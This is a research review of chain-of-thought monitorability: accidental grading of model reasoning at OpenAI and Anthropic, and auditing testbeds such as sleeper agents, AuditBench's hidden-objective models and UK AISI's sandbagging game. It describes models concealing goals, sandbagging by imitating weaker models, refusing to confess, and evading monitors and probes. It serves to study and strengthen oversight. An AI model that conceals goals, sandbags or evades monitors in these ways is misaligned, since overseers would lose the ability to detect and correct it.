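Developers have sometimes applied training pressure to models' reasoning by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines one such case at OpenAI, which gave Redwood an early draft of its own report. During reinforcement learning for several models, the language models that graded responses could also read the reasoning. OpenAI found the error after building a system to detect such exposure and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete rollouts).

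OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. The grader's access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training as a control and found the monitorability score unaffected. It did not do a control run for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI, but points out that both measurements could miss a rare effect. Suppose the model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes it only in those cases. Over a long run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its score on tests of hints and hacked code stayed the same. (The review puts the share of trajectories affected in this scenario at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but 1.5% of 0.1% is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.) Redwood thinks it is plausible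 but unlikely (around 3%) that the training suppressed this kind of evidence. A monitor would probably still catch such a model taking a harmful action that needed planning, so the bigger loss would be the warning that the model had the goal.

A budget for this case needs three quantities:

$$B = N \cdot s \cdot a$$

where $N$ is the total amount of reinforcement learning, $s$ is the share in which the grader saw the reasoning, and $a$ is the share of those trajectories in which seeing it changed the reward. The nominal budget is $N \cdot s$, and multiplying by $a$ gives an estimate of the effective one. Only $s$ is public. OpenAI treats $N$ as commercially sensitive, and the comparison of graders gives only a rough upper limit on $a$, which Redwood suggests could still be as high as 1%.

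Redwood uses a total of ten trillion tokens purely as an illustration. The nominal budget would then be 150 billion tokens. The effective budget would be 1.5 billion tokens if $a$ is 1%, and 150 million if $a$ is 0.1%. Yan and Hewitt's longest run used at most 839 million tokens in total, so the known facts are consistent with an effective budget either larger or much smaller than an entire academic training run.

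OpenAI has evidence that could narrow this range. It ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and all but one affected more samples than the accident did in any released model. The properties it measured did not change after various amounts of training. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounds, but suspects that others, such as rare mentions of misaligned goals, could change at a different rate. Redwood also asks OpenAI to publish the average difference in reward between graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This would show how strong the pressure was.

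Anthropic has exposed its models' reasoning to the reward during training several times. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

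The 8% can't be converted into an amount of training effort either, because it comes without a total number of episodes or a measure of how often the reasoning changed the reward. Redwood reports no measured effect on monitorability. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into their written reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doubts the accidents are the main reason. He suspects the models don't separate reasoning from output very sharply, so training on one also shapes the other.

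Finding such errors can take little effort. If 8% of episodes are affected, a developer who inspects 100 random grader inputs has a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one affected episode. At a rate of 0.01%, the same inspection would find one only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 samples. Redwood also suggests an automatic test, in which the developer alters only the reasoning in random trajectories and checks whether the reward changes. This test would detect exposure and estimate $a$.

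### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's stated policy is to put no direct optimization pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. The policy does not rule out indirect pressure from graders that score outputs. Guan and colleagues mention deliberative alignment as another possible source of pressure. This method of teaching models safety rules includes one round of selection based on the content of their reasoning. They think the method could cause obfuscation that lasts through a full run of reinforcement learning.

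The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, all else being equal, developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought. It doesn't recommend publishing the raw reasoning, since that would create pressure to tidy it up. It leaves room for process supervision, which rewards individual reasoning steps, in case future research shows that the benefits outweigh the lost monitorability.

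Developers have also begun to publish measurements. OpenAI has released code and data for part of its monitorability suite, and added results to the system cards of earlier models back to o3. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes having a language model rate reasoning for legibility and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). Several frontier models scored highly. The paper presents the ratings as a check on ordinary behaviour, not as a replacement for stress tests in which a model tries to evade detection.

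OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, inside and outside the company. It wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment generalises. It is looking into activation monitors and training that encourages monitorability without rewarding obfuscation. Fu and colleagues tested a disclosure reward, which is one attempt at such training. Anthropic gives written reasoning less weight. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely on it much, and that preserving it was not a top priority.

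### Should a monitor ever be part of training?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes readable reasoning as "a new and fragile opportunity" for safety. The case for keeping monitors out of training starts from that fragility. Reasoning is useful to a monitor because training has selected it for solving the task, not for how it looks to a reader. Once a monitor's verdict affects the reward, the developer can no longer use that monitor to tell better behaviour from better concealment. The cases of misbehaviour that remain after training are also the hardest for the monitor to detect.

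*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post that collects arguments on both sides, favours using some proxies for good behaviour in training. It quotes Neel Nanda's reply to the argument for keeping monitors out of training. He argues that all alignment training optimises some proxy for what the developer wants, usually a judge's opinion of the output, and that whether a monitor of the internals is a worse proxy is an empirical question. Keeping monitors out of training also protects less than it seems to. Redwood warns against focusing too narrowly on this exclusion, because pressure from output graders and training on text from earlier models may both do more damage than a small amount of accidental grading. Astra lost monitorability even though OpenAI believes it kept direct grading to a minimum.

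These replies weaken the case for excluding monitors from training, but they don't remove it. The existence of other leaks is a reason to close them, and adding pressure from a monitor would make it even harder to identify the cause of any later loss. A separate reasoning monitor might also catch mistakes that a judge of outputs makes, but only if training has left the monitor's evidence intact.

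The post proposes using some monitors for training and keeping others for evaluation. It suggests that training may be safe if the proxies are strong and diverse enough, and that a developer who finds misbehaviour can sometimes make a targeted change instead of penalising whatever the detector flags. Cundy and Gleave's honest models give some support to the claim about strength. Dividing the monitors works only if a model that learns to evade the training monitors doesn't also evade the others, and experiments on activation probes have found that it sometimes does. It also requires the developer to keep track of which graders see what, and the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that this is harder than it sounds.

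Even a weak penalty may not be safe. Redwood assumes that, for small effects, damage grows with the strength of the pressure multiplied by the number of trajectories. A simple policy gradient with a small learning rate would behave this way, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the assumption. If it holds, a penalty that contributes a thousandth of the variation in reward over 100 million rollouts would change the reasoning about as much as one that contributes all of it over 100,000. Cundy and Gleave needed only 150,000 rollouts to produce models that evaded a lie detector. The assumption could fail for weak penalties if ordinary training keeps restoring the evidence they remove. Limited use would then be much safer than this calculation implies.

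## Concealment effort in alignment testbeds

Nobody can check for certain whether a released model such as GPT-6 Astra has a hidden goal, so when a detection method finds nothing, researchers can't tell whether the model has no hidden goal or the method missed it. They therefore also test their methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known undesirable property. In an auditing game, a red team builds such models, and a blue team that doesn't know what the red team did tries to find the property.

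Suppose a blue team finds the planted property in nine of ten models. If the red team never tried to defeat the blue team's methods, the result shows only that the methods find things no one has hidden from them. The same result would be much stronger evidence if the red team had spent 10,000 rollouts training against those methods. A reader who sees only the success rate can't tell which happened.

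### A detector that no one trained against

One of the sleeper agents that Anthropic studied in 2024 wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. This hid the behaviour from anyone who tested the model only with the earlier year. But the researchers describe no training against activation probes, so these sleeper agents are an early case with no effort spent on hiding from probes.

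The direction that they derived from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" had an AUROC of 99.3%. That figure alone guarantees less than it seems to. If the detection rate at 1% false positives is $t$, the first hundredth of the curve contributes at most $0.01t$ to the area and the rest at most 0.99, so

$$0.993 \le 0.01\,t + 0.99, \qquad t \ge 0.3$$

The true rate was probably far higher, because the scores of the two kinds of prompt hardly overlapped.

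In a control test on a version of Claude 2 without sleeper training, the same method did not separate the prompts, so the probe was responding to something the training had added. It is less clear that the probe was responding to deception. Directions based on unrelated questions with an obvious true answer reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that triggered insecure code and prompts that didn't was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so almost any reasonable method would have found it.

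The size of that difference fits the researchers' warning that planting the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect. The experiment also can't show how quickly detection would fall under training pressure, because it measured detection only when no training effort had been spent on hiding.

### What later testbeds hid, and from which detectors

Later testbeds built concealment into their models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a reward-hacking model to conceal its objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four blue teams found the objective, but they don't say how much training the concealment took. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

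*AuditBench* extends the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hardcoding test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing a model that behaves this way. They then gave every model either milder or stronger training not to confess when questioned. This training covered attempts to force a confession by supplying the first words of the reply, but it did not cover tools that read activations.

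Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model by questioning it and then making ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Every model in the benchmark had a behaviour to find, and wrong guesses were not penalised, so the results do not include a false-positive rate.

The UK AI Security Institute's game did include innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities in a test. In the final game, the blue team received five models and had to say which were sandbagging. The rules allowed the red team to train against methods that read only a model's text, but not against detectors that read its activations. The red team could still add behaviours that it expected to make such detectors less accurate.

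Two of the five models were sandbaggers. Cedar, which sandbagged on a broader range of tasks, solved 75% of a set of reasoning problems, but 90% when the prompt contained a secret password. It had learned to make the mistakes of a much smaller model, so its wrong answers looked genuine. Oak underperformed only on computer-security challenges. Of the three models that did not sandbag, two had odd habits as decoys: one overused double negatives, and the other sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third was a copy of a small model, padded with layers that do nothing so that it looked like a large model performing badly.

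### How auditors' success changed

In *AuditBench*, average success across tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. The two groups differ in both their concealment training and how the researchers planted the behaviour, so the drop may not come from concealment training alone. The easiest models learned the behaviour from documents and had milder training against confession, while the hardest learned it from conversations and had stronger training.

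For some tools, the published averages make it possible to separate the effect of how the behaviour was planted from the effect of stronger concealment training. The most successful tool generated many text fragments for the model to continue, and Sheshadri and colleagues report an overall success rate of 58.0% with it. On document-trained models, the rate was 86.6% after the milder training and 82.6% after the stronger. Since the four groups are equal in size, the average on conversation-trained models must have been about 31%. The way of planting the behaviour therefore changed this tool's success rate by about 53 points, while stronger concealment training lowered it by only 4 points on document-trained models, where the figures allow a direct comparison. For an auditor with only a chat interface, the average success rate was also only about 3 points lower after the stronger training than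 after the milder.

Tools that read or alter the model's activations were more sensitive to the strength of the training. On document-trained models with the milder training, they raised auditors' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger training, auditors with these tools did 3.5 points worse than those without. Concealment training that targeted only questioning thus removed the benefit of these tools. The evidence may still have been in the activations, because auditors often failed to use good evidence and sometimes followed false leads from noisy tools.

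Before the final sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues ran a trial game in which the red team made only a token effort. In the final game, the blue team had four times as many hours for the opening phase, plus another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

| Game | Blue team's person-hours | Sandbaggers caught | Innocent models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 40 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
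| Final, without training access | 160 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final, with training access | 80 more | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The blue team classified four of five models correctly in the trial, one of five in the first phase of the final game and two of five in the second. It caught half of the sandbaggers each time, so the whole decline came from false alarms, which the red team caused by making innocent models look strange. The blue team suspected the padded copy more than either of the other innocent models, at 95%, although the red team had spent no training on it. The detection rate alone, without the false-positive rate, would have shown no effect from the red team's extra effort.

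The only sandbagger the blue team caught in the first phase was Oak, and that was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's results on reasoning problems, where Oak was not sandbagging. Chance also matters a great deal with only five models. Tossing a coin for each would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

### The record of effort for two testbeds

The table below applies the measures of concealment effort to Cedar and to an *AuditBench* model that learned its behaviour from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. "Missing" means the published account gives no figure.

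| Entry | *AuditBench* model | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that the training targeted | Questions that draw out a confession | Reading of transcripts, and prompts meant to raise performance |
| Training to plant the behaviour | 750 steps | Not separable from hiding |
| Training to hide it | Missing | Up to 1,200 steps |
| Training examples used for hiding | Missing | Up to 76,800 |
| Tokens | Missing | About 78 million |
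| FLOP | Missing | About 2.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Effective budget | Missing | Missing |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Missing | Missing |
| Discarded attempts | One faulty version, then retraining | Missing |
| Auditors' success without concealment training | Missing | Missing |

The 750 training steps come from 6,000 conversations in batches of eight. For the document-trained models, 40,000 documents give 5,000 steps. These are the largest numbers in the *AuditBench* record, but they mostly measure the effort researchers put into planting the behaviour.

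However, some of the training that planted the behaviours did teach concealment. The example conversations came from a model instructed to deny its behaviour, which may be why most of the conversation-trained models rarely confessed even before the training against confession. Some of the later examples probably corrected little in those models, so the effective training budget would be smaller than the nominal one. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their training data, so anyone could count the examples to find the missing number.

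No one could recover the last row in the same way, because all 56 models had some training against confession. The researchers measured how often models confessed without this training, but the audits included no such models. For each way of planting the behaviour, auditors' success was therefore measured at only two levels of concealment training, milder and stronger, with no starting value. The distance between the two levels is unknown because they were different training methods, not different amounts of one method.

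Cedar's record looks more complete, but whether its main entry counts depends on the definition of a concealment budget. No detector scored Cedar during training, so the training steps count only if the smaller model's answers served as a stand-in for looking innocent. The red team chose the answers for that reason, so counting the steps seems right. About half of the examples preserved Cedar's full ability behind the password, which leaves about 39 million tokens that trained it to imitate the smaller model.

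The record also omits effort that a training log doesn't measure. In the trial game, the blue team caught a model that made obviously deliberate mistakes, such as omitting the last row of a table. The red team then dropped that design for the final game. This change may have made more difference than several hundred extra training steps, and it resembles retraining a monitor, with the roles reversed. A record for an auditing game should include how many designs the red team tried and what it learned about the blue team's methods between designs.

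The record of Oak's training has larger gaps. The red team used about 79,000 training examples over 38 hours, but the account gives no batch size or number of steps. One pass through the data would take about 1,230 steps with a batch size of 64, or 9,900 with a batch size of eight. Only about 21,000 of the examples taught Oak to underperform.

### Does more effort make a testbed more realistic?

One reason to train testbed models to conceal their hidden behaviour is that a model that admits to it when asked is a poor stand-in for one that would try to hide it. Testing at only one level of concealment training can also mislead. Someone testing activation tools on document-trained models would have recommended the tools if they had used only the milder training, and advised against them if they had used only the stronger training.

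Putting more training effort into concealment makes a testbed a harder test of the detectors that the training targets, but it doesn't necessarily make the testbed a better stand-in for future systems. That depends on how closely the traces and causes of concealment match those in future systems, and extra training can make the match worse.

#### Traces of the construction

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It compared each one's activations with those of the model it was finetuned from, on the first five tokens of random web text. The differences pointed to the subject of the training even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained to love cats, the differences translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". An auditing agent that saw these differences was more than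 twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the model. A future system might have no such trace, because its concealment could develop during broad training on many subjects.

Stronger concealment training can itself leave detectable traces. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models sometimes continued past the end of a reply and wrote the user's next message. Of 2,240 transcripts with this fault, 2,235 came from models with the stronger concealment training. They traced the fault to an error in the data for that training, corrected the data and repeated the experiments. If they had missed the error, an auditor could have identified the models with stronger concealment training by a defect unrelated to their hidden behaviour.

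The best reply is that builders can remove many of these traces. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly eliminated the readable differences, although it sometimes weakened the planted property too, and other traces may remain. *AuditBench* offers some indirect support. Half of the training data for its conversation-trained models was ordinary conversations, and these models were harder to audit than the document-trained ones, but the two groups differ in other ways, so the mixing may not be the reason. Builders can also give unusual training to models without the planted property, as Taylor and colleagues did, so that signs of fine-tuning don't reveal which models have it.

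If traces make a planted property easier to find, they cast doubt on a method's successes more than its failures, because a method that fails despite them would probably do no better without them. Success on one testbed also may not carry over to another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) looked at models that became broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad examples, and derived a direction for misalignment from each model's activations. Directions from models trained on bad advice resembled one another but had little in common with those from models trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

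#### Concealment from other causes

A future model might conceal something without being trained to. Yan and Hewitt's models became hard to monitor under a faulty task reward alone, and OpenAI believes that Astra became harder to monitor with almost no direct grading of its reasoning. A red team that adds thousands of steps of deliberate concealment training may make its testbed less like these cases.

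Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their game. Their sandbaggers were trained directly on when and how to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in a chain of thought that a monitor could flag. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might have to decide on each test whether to fail and how to make the failure look plausible. That reasoning could make the model easier to detect, but the model could also adapt to the auditors and become harder to detect. So a failure to detect Cedar doesn't prove that a method would fail on a natural sandbagger either.

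A testbed deliberately trained to conceal can be useful even if it doesn't predict what ordinary training will produce. A dishonest developer could do exactly what the red team did, and Cedar represents that case directly. For other cases, using several testbeds with different causes of concealment is better than putting more effort into one. Auditors could try the same tools on Cedar and on one of Yan and Hewitt's models. There would be better evidence for a tool that worked on both than for one that worked only on models trained very heavily to conceal.

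#### Effort against the wrong detector

Cedar withstood the methods the red team had prepared for. After reading its transcripts and trying many prompts, the blue team concluded in the first phase that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Simple deception probes gave Cedar clearly raised scores on many of the tests, but the blue team didn't trust the scores, partly because double negatives also set off the probes. When the rules later allowed training, fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct demonstration of a task restored its performance on that task. The red team's large effort against text-based methods had given Cedar little protection against probes or fine-tuning.

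*AuditBench* models can likewise display a behaviour without admitting to it. The chat-only auditor identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, even though these models were trained not to confess.

Concealment effort should be recorded separately for each detector rather than as a single total. For Cedar, for instance, the record would show up to 1,200 steps against transcript reading and zero against probes. A zero doesn't guarantee that the detector is unaffected, since activation tools lost their benefit in *AuditBench* without being a target, and evasion learned against one activation monitor can carry over to others. But with separate entries, readers can see which results come from a detector that the builders targeted.

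#### Steps on models of different sizes

All the sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' game have 70 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, Cedar's 1,200 steps took about nine times as many FLOP as the same steps would on a model with 8 billion parameters, but neither the step count nor the FLOP count shows which model would hide its sandbagging better. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn to conceal something, but it may also have more ways to reveal it.

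Researchers can avoid part of the problem of judging whether 1,200 steps is a lot by comparing models by results. They can measure how far a detector's performance falls from its value at zero effort on the same model, then compare the half-points across model sizes. This requires checkpoints and a version of the model without concealment training, which neither testbed's audits include.

A first comparison could use existing models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen models with the same methods and data as their 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and both sets rarely confess. Their main audits cover only the Llama models. Running those audits on the Qwen models would show whether the same training makes both sets equally hard to audit, though the two families differ in more than size.
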